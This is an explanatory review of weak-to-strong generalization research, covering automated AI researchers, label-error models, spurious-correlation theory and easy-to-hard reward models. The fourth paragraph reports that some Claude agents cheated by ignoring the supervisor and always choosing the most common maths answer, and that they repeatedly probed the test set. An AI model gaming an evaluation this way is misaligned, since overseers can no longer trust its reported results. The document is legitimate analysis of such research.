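In 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong training (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. In the main task, a supervisor with half a billion parameters trained a student with four billion to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 23% after spending seven days tuning four published methods. The Claude agents reached 97% after five days and about $18,000 in computing costs.

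One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 78%, estimates the supervisor's error rate for each item. It builds on the Dawid–Skene model, which gives each annotator fixed error rates, but lets those rates depend on features of the item. These include the supervisor's confidence, the student's prediction, and how stable that prediction is when the prompt is reworded. The method then uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the student's prediction.

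Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right on 90% of items like this one, the weights are 0.8 × 0.1 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 for B, so A's probability falls to 31%. If the supervisor is right on only 60% of such items, the weights are 0.8 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.6, and A's probability falls only to 73%. The student trains on these revised probabilities, and the method then repeats the estimate with the improved student.

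Another of their methods, which had a PGR of 75%, keeps only labels that are easy to predict from the student's activations and that match the labels of similar items. This removes isolated errors, but it would probably do harm if the errors followed a simple pattern, as in the sets with wrong labels on long prompts, because those wrong labels are also easy to predict and match those of similar items.

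The 97% should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever worked on the test set. Some also cheated, for instance by ignoring the supervisor and always choosing the most common answer to a maths problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries. Transfer to new tasks is a better test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 94% on maths and 47% on code, while the runner-up reached 75% on maths and made performance worse on code.

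When the team tried the item-by-item error model on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They found that the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. By Bayes' rule, a student that gives A and B equal chances can't correct the supervisor's label, because the revised probability depends on that label alone. The team had elicited the preferences in only one simple way and suspect that a better one would help.

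### Labels from people

All the supervisors so far were models. Canavan and colleagues write that fine-tuning on erroneous human supervision can make a language model worse, and cite *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025). *Critique Fine-Tuning* does show models getting worse, but the errors did not come only from people. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 solutions to questions from educational websites, mostly in mathematics. Language models had extracted and rewritten the solutions, and nobody had checked them. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks.

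| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Unchecked solutions | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Solutions that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Critiques of the unchecked solutions | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Wang and colleagues say that more than half of the unchecked solutions were wrong, although GPT-4o judged about 56% correct among those it critiqued. Either way, the error rate was far above a normal dataset's. Training on the unchecked solutions cut Qwen2.5-7B's score by nearly half, while training on solutions that had passed a check slightly improved it. The harm didn't consistently grow with difficulty. DeepSeek-Math's score on simple word problems fell from 64.3% to 34.7%, but its score on olympiad problems rose slightly, from 4.5% to 6.2%.

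In the last row of the table, the models were given the same kind of flawed solutions but trained to produce GPT-4o's critiques of them. All three improved a great deal, whereas training to imitate wrong solutions had done harm. Training on GPT-4o's own solutions to the same questions helped two of the models less and slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score, to 36.8, so access to a stronger model doesn't fully explain the gain from critiques.

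Studies with real annotators are rarer. *REALM* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned on crowdsourced labels learned the errors of unreliable annotators. It proposes estimating each annotator's expertise during training and giving less weight to labels from less expert annotators. On three datasets whose annotators varied in skill, this method beat the best alternative in all 12 configurations, by 2.9 points on average. Like the Dawid–Skene model, the method would probably miss an error that nearly all annotators share.

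Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compared human labels with labels that a model had produced for itself. Their method searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked correct, and α here sets the balance between them. A set scores well if its labels follow a single idea that the model already understands.

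On a dataset of paired chatbot replies, a model trained on these labels was substantially more accurate than one trained on a single human label per pair. The answer key was the majority vote of four people, so the result shows that the method avoided errors that individual annotators make but the majority does not, but not whether it avoided errors that most annotators share.

In a second task, the model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to identify which the man had written. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answer key didn't depend on annotators' judgement. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs. The model reached 80% with its own labels, the same as with correct ones, and did worse when prompted with 48 examples labelled by people.

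Those 48 labels were only 53.8% accurate, so they contained very little information. Even if the errors had been random, the model would have needed about 170 times as many examples as with correct labels, according to Diochnos's bound. The model may have done worse because the labels were so uninformative, rather than because it learned the annotators' mistaken ideas about how men and women write. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to check whether the model and the annotators got the same pairs wrong.

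The self-labelling method did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better, because nothing in the question hinted at that preference. People's labels are still needed when the task is to learn what particular people want, and in those cases it can be hard to say which of their judgements are errors.

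## Bird photographs labelled from the background

Photographs of ducks usually show water, and photographs of woodpeckers usually don't. An image classifier trained on such photographs may judge a bird partly by its background, and will then tend to misclassify a duck on a lawn. If that classifier supervises a stronger student, the student might learn to recognise birds or to rely on the background too. Liu, Dong and Lei studied this problem in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, with a mathematical theory and experiments on four sets of images. Their results are easier to follow after a simpler theory, which separates the errors a student inherits from the errors it filters out.

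### Inherited and filtered errors

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. Their simplest student has a fixed set of features and can only output weighted sums of them. With unlimited labels, it learns the weighted sum closest to those labels, which is called the projection of the labels onto the functions the student can represent.

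Suppose a student estimates house prices from floor area alone. Its supervisor overprices large houses, and also overprices houses on the north side of every street and underprices those on the south side by the same amount. The student will learn to overprice large houses, because that error depends on floor area. It can't learn the error that depends on the side of the street, which averages out among houses of the same size.

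Any supervisor's error splits in this way into a part that the student inherits and a part that it filters out. The truth also has a part that the student can't represent. With a projection, the average squares of these parts add up:

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = part of the truth it can't represent + inherited part

Even with correct labels, the student would have some error because it can't represent part of the truth. Li and Cai give an example in which this minimum error is 2, with two cases in which the supervisor's error is 5.

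| | Inherited part | Filtered part | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student filters most of the error | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Student inherits most of the error | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The two supervisors are equally accurate, but the student trained on one supervisor's labels is more accurate than that supervisor, while the student trained on the other's is less accurate. A student improves on its supervisor only if the supervisor error it filters out is larger than its own error floor.

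This roughly fits the linear-probe experiment of Burns and colleagues, though the fit is inexact because probes use a different measure of error. The student in that experiment could represent its limited supervisor's errors but not random label flips, so it kept most of the supervisor's errors and removed most of the flips.

Accuracy is therefore an unreliable way to choose between supervisors. Suppose two supervisors make unrelated errors. One has an error of 10, of which the student would inherit 0.1, and the other has an error of 1.1, of which the student would inherit 1. Weighting them to get the most accurate combined labels puts 90% of the weight on the more accurate supervisor, and the student inherits an error of 0.81. The best weights for the student put 91% on the less accurate supervisor, which reduces the inherited error to 0.09. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between these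 two inherited errors can be arbitrarily large. In a simulation they constructed, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally, but 0.34 when they had more structure. They leave open how often real supervisors behave like this.

A student with a penalty on large weights doesn't fit the simple formula, because the penalty shrinks its outputs towards zero, and this error can cancel one of the supervisor's. In an extreme example from Li and Cai, the right answer is 1 and the student halves every label. It outputs 0.5 when trained on correct labels, but exactly 1 when trained on wrong labels of 2.

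### The same error on harder items

The formula applies to items like those the student trained on. The following illustration goes beyond Li and Cai's results to show what might happen on harder ones. Suppose a student has inherited an error of b × s, where s measures a shortcut and b is how much the supervisor relied on it. The average squared cost of the error is then

b² × E[s²]

where E[s²] is the average of s² over the items. Let s be the number of pages by which an answer is longer or shorter than usual, and suppose the supervisor adds 0.2 points to its rating for each extra page and subtracts as much for each missing one.

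If answers to easy questions are typically one page away from the usual length, the squared error is 0.2² × 1², or 0.04. If answers to hard questions are typically three pages away, it is 0.2² × 3², or 0.36. The student applies the same rule to both, but the squared error is nine times as large on the hard questions because their answers are further from the usual length. On the easy questions, a squared error of 0.04 could easily go unnoticed among other errors.

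The illustration assumes that the student applies the same b to much longer answers and that the inherited error is unrelated to the student's other errors on hard questions. Projection guarantees the second assumption only for items like the training items, so on harder ones the two kinds of error could partly cancel or add to each other.

### Misfit as a measure of gain

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* relates a student's gain over its supervisor to its *misfit*, the average squared difference between its outputs and the labels it trained on. Li and Cai's formula explains this relation. If the student can represent the truth, its floor is zero and its outputs differ from its labels only by the part of the error it filters out, so its gain equals its misfit. This would be useful in practice because misfit can be measured without correct labels.

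*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to many other losses, including cross-entropy, which is used for classification. Mulgund and Pabbaraju first assume that the student's possible functions form a convex set, meaning that a mixture of any two of them is also in the set. Since this rarely holds in practice, they also prove a version for mixtures of k strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

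Misfit is misleading when the student can't represent the truth. If the student from Li and Cai's example trains on perfect labels, its misfit is 2, because it can't reproduce them. If we read that misfit as a gain, we would conclude that the student is better than its labels by 2, when it is worse by 2. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* accounts for this with an error term that shrinks as the functions the student can represent get closer to the truth.

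### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

A large neural network can represent almost any pattern of errors, so limits on what it can represent don't fully explain why it corrects some of them. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain these corrections by how the student treats similar items. Suppose the student tends to give the same answer to an item and its close neighbours, such as two paraphrases of one sentence. If a mislabelled item has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student can fit the wrong label only by getting some of those neighbours wrong too. Training then favours correcting the label, which Lang and colleagues call *pseudolabel correction*.

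They measure how well the two kinds of item are connected with a number c. If c is 0.8, then any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled items that matters for the proof, say half of them, has neighbours among at least 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and under some further conditions, they prove that within each class

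student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the share of labels that are wrong. With c at zero, this is the obvious bound, since a student can only be wrong where it disagrees with its label or the label is wrong. Once c is above two-thirds, the last term is negative and the bound is lower than the student's disagreement with its labels.

To test the theory, they labelled film reviews with a crude rule. A review was positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise unlabelled. The student was a simple classifier built on the features of a pretrained language model. The table gives its worst results from five training runs, and the bounds come from a tighter version of the formula.

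| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Labels wrong | 11% | 33% |
| Connection between wrong and right labels (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student disagreed with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Upper bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student wrong | 4% | 35% |
| Student wrong on reviews without labels | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference, though two classes in one dataset are weak evidence. A student that only counted words could have matched every label from "incredible" and "horrible" alone. But the student also did much better than chance on the unlabelled reviews, so it had learned more than the rule.

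A shortcut can prevent this kind of correction, which relies on connections between mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs. If a supervisor mislabels nearly every duck on a lawn, and the student's features place those photographs close together and far from ducks on water, the mislabelled photographs have few correctly labelled neighbours. The student can then fit the wrong labels and still fit the other labels almost as well.

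### Errors that every supervisor shares

Calculating how much of a supervisor's error a student will inherit requires knowing the true labels. A developer can't avoid this by training a student on each of several supervisors and comparing all their outputs on unlabelled data. As described in the discussion of crowds, votes contain no evidence of an error that every voter shares. Li and Cai show that the same problem affects the choice of supervisor, even with unlimited unlabelled data and any number of trial students.

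The argument starts by adding any amount h to the truth and subtracting h from every supervisor's error. Each supervisor's output is the truth plus its error, so the outputs don't change, and neither do the students trained on them. Comparing supervisors therefore reveals only how their errors differ.

Li and Cai construct two possible worlds to show that this matters in practice. Each item has three features, u, v and z, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first supervisor outputs 2u + z + v and the second outputs −2u + z − v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so training on the first supervisor's labels teaches it 2u + z. The table gives errors for that supervisor and its student under two possible truths.

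| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Student's error with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 |

The student is worse than its supervisor if the truth is ½u + v, and better if it is −½u − v. The best weights for combining the two supervisors also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8. Without correct labels, a developer cannot observe any difference between the two cases, so any method of predicting whether the student will improve on its supervisor must fail at least half the time in one of them.

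A few correct labels can be enough to choose how much weight to give each supervisor. Li and Cai prove that, with m supervisors and n randomly chosen items with correct labels, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n. The constant depends on the size and noisiness of the correct labels but not on the student's number of features. Choosing weights for five supervisors therefore takes far fewer correct labels than training a large student from scratch.

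In the simulations where the same unknown quantity decided every case, 100 to 110 correct labels were enough to tell, with an error rate of 10%, whether students would beat their supervisors, both for 2 cases and for 256. When the cases were unrelated, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749.

Random checks can still miss a rare cue. If a cue appears in one item in 500, a random sample of 300 items has about a 55% chance of containing no example. Because it is rare, the cue may matter little on the easy items, but it may be common on harder ones. The check also fails if the people who provide the labels share the supervisors' misconception.

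### When balancing the photographs hurts

Liu, Dong and Lei consider a supervisor and a student that can both represent the truth, so neither has a floor. They divide images into a majority with the usual background and a minority with an unusual one, such as a duck on land. Three shares then matter:

- η_ℓ is the minority's share of the correctly labelled images used to train the supervisor (in the theory, these labels contain random noise).
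- η_u is its share of the images that the supervisor labels for the student.
- η_t is its share of the test images.

Their theory is for numerical answers. The main theorem gives the average squared error when there are many training examples and features, and far more images for the student than for the supervisor:

supervisor's error = σ²γ × [p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ²]

student's error = σ²γ × [p_TS + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖² / σ_ξ²]

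Here σ² is the amount of random noise in the supervisor's training labels, and γ is the number of features that describe the bird divided by the number of those labels. p_T is one plus the number of background features the supervisor uses, and p_TS is one plus a measure of how many of those features the student shares. The vectors μ_T and μ_S describe how far apart the two groups of images are in the supervisor's and the student's background features, and σ_ξ is the spread within each group. Ξ measures how much the two models' background features overlap.

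The formulas become much simpler when the background features don't overlap. Then Ξ is zero and p_TS is 1, and with D = ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² the student's error is

σ²γ × [1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² D]

The student therefore does best when its images have the same minority share as the supervisor's training images, even if both sets are badly unbalanced. The supervisor is most reliable near the average background of its training images, just as a line fitted to noisy points is most reliable near the middle of the points. A student that doesn't share the supervisor's background features can't copy how the supervisor's answers vary with the background, so it learns what the supervisor would answer at the average background of the student's images. That answer is most reliable when the two averages match.

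The table applies the formulas to invented values, with p_T set to 3, D set to 40 and half the test images in the minority. Errors are in units of σ²γ.

| Minority share, supervisor's images | Minority share, student's images | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11.1 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| 40% | 40% | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Balancing the student's images removes most of its advantage over a supervisor trained on 5% minority images. If the supervisor was trained on nearly balanced images, a student given unbalanced ones does worse than the supervisor.

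In this simplified case, the student's error doesn't depend on η_t, so the student is equally accurate on usual and unusual backgrounds even when its error is 9.1. Equal accuracy across groups therefore doesn't show that a student has avoided its supervisor's errors. When the models' background features do overlap, the student's accuracy can differ between groups, and the best minority share for its images may differ from the supervisor's.

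### Four sets of images

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on classification tasks, using five pretrained vision models as supervisors and students and training only a final classifier on top of each. The original training set for one task, Waterbirds, has 1,057 waterbirds on water but only 56 on land, and 3,498 landbirds on land but only 184 on water. The test sets they built were all balanced, except the one for ImageNet-9, which had random backgrounds.

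In the experiment, the supervisor's training data stayed fixed while the minority share of the student's images varied. The last two columns of the table show how many of the ten pairs of models behaved as the theory predicts when the student's images became more balanced.

| Dataset | What usually goes together | Minority share in original data | Balanced supervisor: student's gain rose | Biased supervisor: student's gain fell |
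|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds with water, landbirds with land | 5% | 10 | 7 |
| BFFHQ | Youth with women, old age with men | 0.5% | 10 | 8 |
| BG-COCO | Cats with indoor scenes, dogs with outdoor ones | 5% | 9 | 8 |
| ImageNet-9 | Each of nine kinds of object with its usual background | 0% | 7 | 9 |

Balancing the student's images usually helped when the supervisor had trained on balanced data and usually hurt when the supervisor had trained on the original, biased data. The supervisor stayed the same in each comparison, so a smaller gain means the student was less accurate. When the supervisor's training data and the student's images were equally biased, the average gain was positive on all four datasets. Accuracy on the worst-performing group showed the same pattern in 22 of 30 cases with a biased supervisor.

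The exceptions show that the theory is only a rough guide to individual pairs of models. Still, collecting more photographs of ducks on land, a standard remedy for a classifier that relies on backgrounds, can make the problem worse if the biased classifier also labels the new photographs.

Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation than the theorem. Suppose a biased supervisor is right on 95% of majority images and 40% of minority ones. If minority images make up 5% of the student's data, about 8% of its labels are wrong. If they make up half, 32.5% are wrong. On majority images, the bird and the background lead to the same label, so these images give the student little reason to prefer one over the other. On minority images they lead to different labels, and the supervisor's labels match the background 60% of the time, so adding these images also pushes the student more towards using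 the background.

### Retraining on confident images

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to mark which images belong to the minority:

1. Train the student on the supervisor's labels as usual.
2. Keep the share of images on which the student is most confident, for example 40%.
3. Retrain the student on those images and the supervisor's labels for them, using a loss that is more tolerant of wrong labels.

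The loss in step 3 is *generalized cross-entropy*:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. With q at 0.7 the loss can't exceed about 1.43, so a wrong label that the student confidently rejects has much less influence on training.

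The table shows how much retraining improved accuracy over ordinary training on the supervisor's labels. The figures are relative, so a 5% improvement on an accuracy of 80% is 4 percentage points.

| Relative improvement (%) | Balanced supervisor, biased images: average | Balanced supervisor, biased images: worst group | Biased supervisor, balanced images: average | Biased supervisor, balanced images: worst group |
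|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 32.2 |
| BFFHQ | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| BG-COCO | 10.5 | 11.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2 | – | 11.2 | – |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved a biased supervisor, balanced images and a model pair that included the vision model MAE. Liu and colleagues compared retraining with the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues only on Waterbirds, where retraining's relative improvement in average accuracy was 5 to 6 percentage points larger.

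With a biased supervisor, most of the benefit came from selecting confident images. Retraining on all the images instead lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 4.8 points on the first three datasets and by 5.1 on ImageNet-9, while going back to the ordinary loss lowered it by at most 1 point. The images on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority, and nearly all of them had correct labels. The method therefore works partly by discarding the ducks on land, which removes many wrong labels and brings the minority share of the student's images closer to that of the supervisor's.

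This depends on the student being less confident where the supervisor is wrong. Like the confidence loss, the method may reinforce a mistake that both have learned. The researchers tuned its two settings, the share of images to keep and q, by trying several values. When they needed separate validation data, they took it from the balanced test set, which has correct labels. A developer without such data would find it harder to choose the settings.

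### Limited data and fixed false beliefs

In Liu and colleagues' theory, the supervisor errs because it has too little data. Both error formulas are multiples of γ, which halves whenever the supervisor's labelled data doubles. With unlimited data, both the supervisor and the student would learn the exact truth, even if only 5% of the supervisor's images belonged to the minority. The unusual backgrounds make the supervisor's errors larger, but they don't make it permanently associate ducks only with water.

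A person's misconception, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains, usually persists as they label more items. Li and Cai's formula allows for such fixed errors because it makes no assumption about where errors come from. A student model that can represent such an error inherits it, however many labels it is trained on. But Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data, and it covers only student models whose outputs depend linearly on their training labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

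Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, model a pretrained student that can already answer a question in several ways and needs the supervisor's labels to learn which to use and how often. The labels contain a bias that doesn't shrink as the supervisor produces more of them. Somerstep and colleagues prove that a student trained on such labels doesn't converge to the truth, even with unlimited data and even if it also trains on data from before the new task.

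Somerstep and colleagues find the same limitation in *label refinement*, where the student sees some of the supervisor's labels and then writes better ones itself. Refinement can help the student choose the right way of answering, but in general some weight remains on the wrong ones. They also construct a method that converges to the truth by statistically separating the ways of answering, but they describe it as idealised and say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

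## Evaluators trained on easy problems with correct labels

A student may do badly on hard items even when its easy labels are all correct, because it didn't learn enough from the easy items. Researchers need to know how much worse it does for this reason before they blame its errors on its annotators.

Correct labels don't guarantee that a student learns the task. The earlier rule accepts any final answer of about the right size. If that rule gave the correct verdict on every easy problem, the labels would fit the rule and the task equally well, and the student could learn the rule and do badly on hard problems.

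### Outcome and process reward models

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested evaluators on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Checking a solution is often easier than writing one, so they expected evaluators to transfer to hard problems better than *generators*, the models that write solutions. They trained three kinds of evaluator on easy problems:

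- An *outcome reward model* predicts whether a whole solution is correct. Its labels come from comparing final answers with the answer key, so nobody has to read the reasoning.
- A *process reward model* predicts whether each step is correct. Its labels came from people in one dataset, PRM800K, and from an automatic method in another, Math-Shepherd.
- A combined model trains on both kinds of label.

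On balanced samples, where guessing would score 50%, the process model judged 80.4% of steps correctly and the outcome model 64.3%. The outcome model was better at judging final answers, at 71.7% compared with 63.5%. The combined model scored 79.8% on steps and 74.4% on final answers. The outcome model's judgments agreed more with the process model's than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, so it seems to have learned something about the reasoning as well.

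### Reranking solutions

One way to use an evaluator is *reranking*. The generator writes many solutions to a problem, and the evaluator's scores help to pick an answer. *Best-of-n* picks the solution with the highest score. *Weighted voting* adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer:

total for an answer = Σ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)

where each p is the evaluator's probability that a step is correct, and the sum runs over the solutions with that answer. A single doubtful step can sink a solution. Ten steps at 0.97 each give a score of 0.74, but lowering one of them to 0.05 gives 0.04.

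In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway. The hallway is 10 metres long. Of the sampled solutions, 99 reached this answer, but 139 reached 36 by mixing up hours and seconds. A majority vote would have chosen 36, but weighted voting chose 10 because the evaluator's scores totalled 23.7 for 10 and 11.3 for 36.

Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and the margin was larger on hard problems. With 34-billion-parameter generators trained on easy problems, a majority vote among 256 solutions solved 43% to 46% of all test problems, depending on the training data. The best reranked result was 52.5%, but it used 1,024 solutions per problem.

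Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit in programming. They trained an outcome model only on introductory questions and had it choose among 16 programs for each question. The table gives results for their larger model.

| Questions solved (%) | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 19.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Evaluator's choice of 16 | 30.0 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| At least one of 16 correct | 44.0 | 18.3 | 8.0 |

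Dividing the second row by the third gives a rough measure of how often the evaluator chose a correct program when there was one: 68%, 58% and 38%. These figures fall as difficulty rises, but the last is based on only eight questions, and the smaller model showed no such decline (49%, 54% and 50%). Harder questions probably also had fewer correct programs among the 16, which makes choosing one harder for any evaluator.

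These experiments show that an evaluator trained on easy problems is useful on hard ones. They don't measure how much worse it performs than one trained on hard problems, because every evaluator used for reranking was trained on easy problems.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

An evaluator can also train a generator through reinforcement learning. The generator writes solutions, the evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. Sun and colleagues compared this with *imitation*, in which a generator learns to reproduce worked solutions. The table shows how many hard problems their 7-billion-parameter generators solved. All the reinforcement learning runs in the table used the PPO algorithm and started from the generator that had imitated easy solutions.

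| Hard problems solved (%) | PRM800K | MetaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all levels | 9.9 | 13.7 |
| Imitation, easy only | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| Imitation, hard only | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer key for easy problems | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer key for all problems | 10.7 | 13.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, evaluator on all problems and answer key for easy ones | 14.9 | 16.0 |

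The evaluator row is the best in both columns, but the differences are so small that chance could easily produce them. Judging from the overall averages, about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so each hard problem is worth about 0.4 points. Generators trained with the evaluator solved about seven more hard problems in the first column, and three more in the second, than generators that only imitated easy solutions. They solved about two more than generators rewarded with the answer key for easy problems.

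The same training raised accuracy much more on easy problems than on hard ones, from 28.2% to 45.4% with PRM800K and from 44.1% to 53.8% with MetaMath. Sun and colleagues stress that their best generator solved 34.0% of all problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier one trained on every level, but far more of the problems it solved were easy than hard. Another algorithm, DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse solutions, did worse on hard problems when its training data included them. On MetaMath, its accuracy on hard problems fell from 16.0% to 10.7%.

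Generators trained to imitate solutions to easy problems also scored only slightly lower on hard problems than those trained on solutions to hard ones. The difference was 0.8 points on one dataset and 0.4 on the other, or about two problems and one problem, respectively. But these generators solved few hard problems, so their scores had little room to fall. The evidence for preferring evaluators to imitation therefore comes mainly from reranking.

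### Six human measures of difficulty

Hase and colleagues did compare training on easy items with training on hard ones, mostly using models that answer questions. Their measure, the *supervision gap recovered*, has the same form as the recovery measure that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used for flawed labels:

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test items, after training on easy items, after training on hard items and without any training.

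"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks" sorted questions by school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The questions came from four datasets covering school and university science, trivia and maths word problems. With Llama-2-70B and ten or fewer examples in the prompt, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), which is the share of the improvement from hard examples that easy examples also give, was between 70% and 100% on all six measures. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, so the result doesn't depend on one definition of difficulty. The small number of examples needed is consistent with the idea that they only bring out what the model already knows.

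The SGR fell when the training examples were much easier than the test questions. On university science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. So 43% of the possible gain was missing with third-grade examples, even though their labels were correct.

### Chess puzzles and difficulty cutoffs

Burns and colleagues tested a wider gap with chess puzzles, in which the model must give the best first move. Lichess rates puzzles as if they were opponents. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1,200 has about a 1% chance of solving a puzzle rated 2,000. The researchers trained models on up to 50,000 puzzles labeled with the correct move, all rated below a cutoff that they varied from 800 to 1,300.

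Training on easy puzzles raised average accuracy across the test puzzles. The models often improved on puzzles rated 1,500 or higher, well above the training range. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, however, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse, which the average alone doesn't show.

The rating is an imperfect measure because it describes the whole sequence of moves, while the model gives only the first. The models had also seen many games by strong players during pretraining, so they could already solve some hard puzzles. Training on easy puzzles may have taught them to prefer the kind of move that solves an easy puzzle. That would be a shortcut learned from correct labels, but the researchers didn't examine which moves the models got wrong.

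For language tasks, the researchers used their capability-based measure of difficulty, the smallest model that consistently gets an item right. If the smallest of four models answers correctly, the second fails and the two largest succeed, the item has the difficulty of the third model. They then ran the following test:

1. Choose a cutoff and keep only the training items at or below it.
2. Draw the same number of items for every cutoff, so that the amount of data doesn't vary.
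3. Train a model on the correct labels for those items.
4. Test it on the same full test set each time.

Accuracy generally rose with the cutoff. Since every label was correct and the number of items was fixed, the lower accuracy at low cutoffs must have come from the choice of items. Small models' accuracy rose and then fell, usually once the training items became too hard for them. Large models often did well even when trained only on easy items. The test set contained items of all difficulties, so these results can't show how much accuracy the models lost on the hard ones.

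### Which findings held up

The decline over wide difficulty gaps has held up best. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the models improved on slightly harder questions but quickly got worse from about the middle of the difficulty range. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Their results are less of a challenge to the high SGRs that Hase and colleagues found over narrower gaps. They compared each trained model with the untrained one but left out the case where training and test items had the same difficulty, so where easy training added nothing on a hard level, hard training might also have added nothing. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training at any level barely improved performance at the others. Their models had also learned to follow instructions beforehand, which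 may have left less knowledge for easy examples to bring out.

The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation has some support outside mathematics competitions. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* reports planning experiments in which plain imitation didn't help on hard instances and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, generalised best. Kordi and colleagues trained only by imitation and didn't test evaluators.

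The most direct evidence on evaluators comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school level (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first mistake, if any, in each solution. An evaluator has to find that mistake, or accept the solution if it has none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

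Zheng and colleagues trained one evaluator on PRM800K's human labels, which cover MATH problems. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that evaluator's accuracy separately for flawed and sound solutions. GPT-4o and o1-mini in the table are general models that were only prompted to check the solution.

| (%) | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
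|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained evaluator: first mistake found | 53.1 | 48.0 | 35.7 | 29.8 |
| Trained evaluator: sound solution accepted | 95.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| Trained evaluator: score | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o: score | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini: score | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

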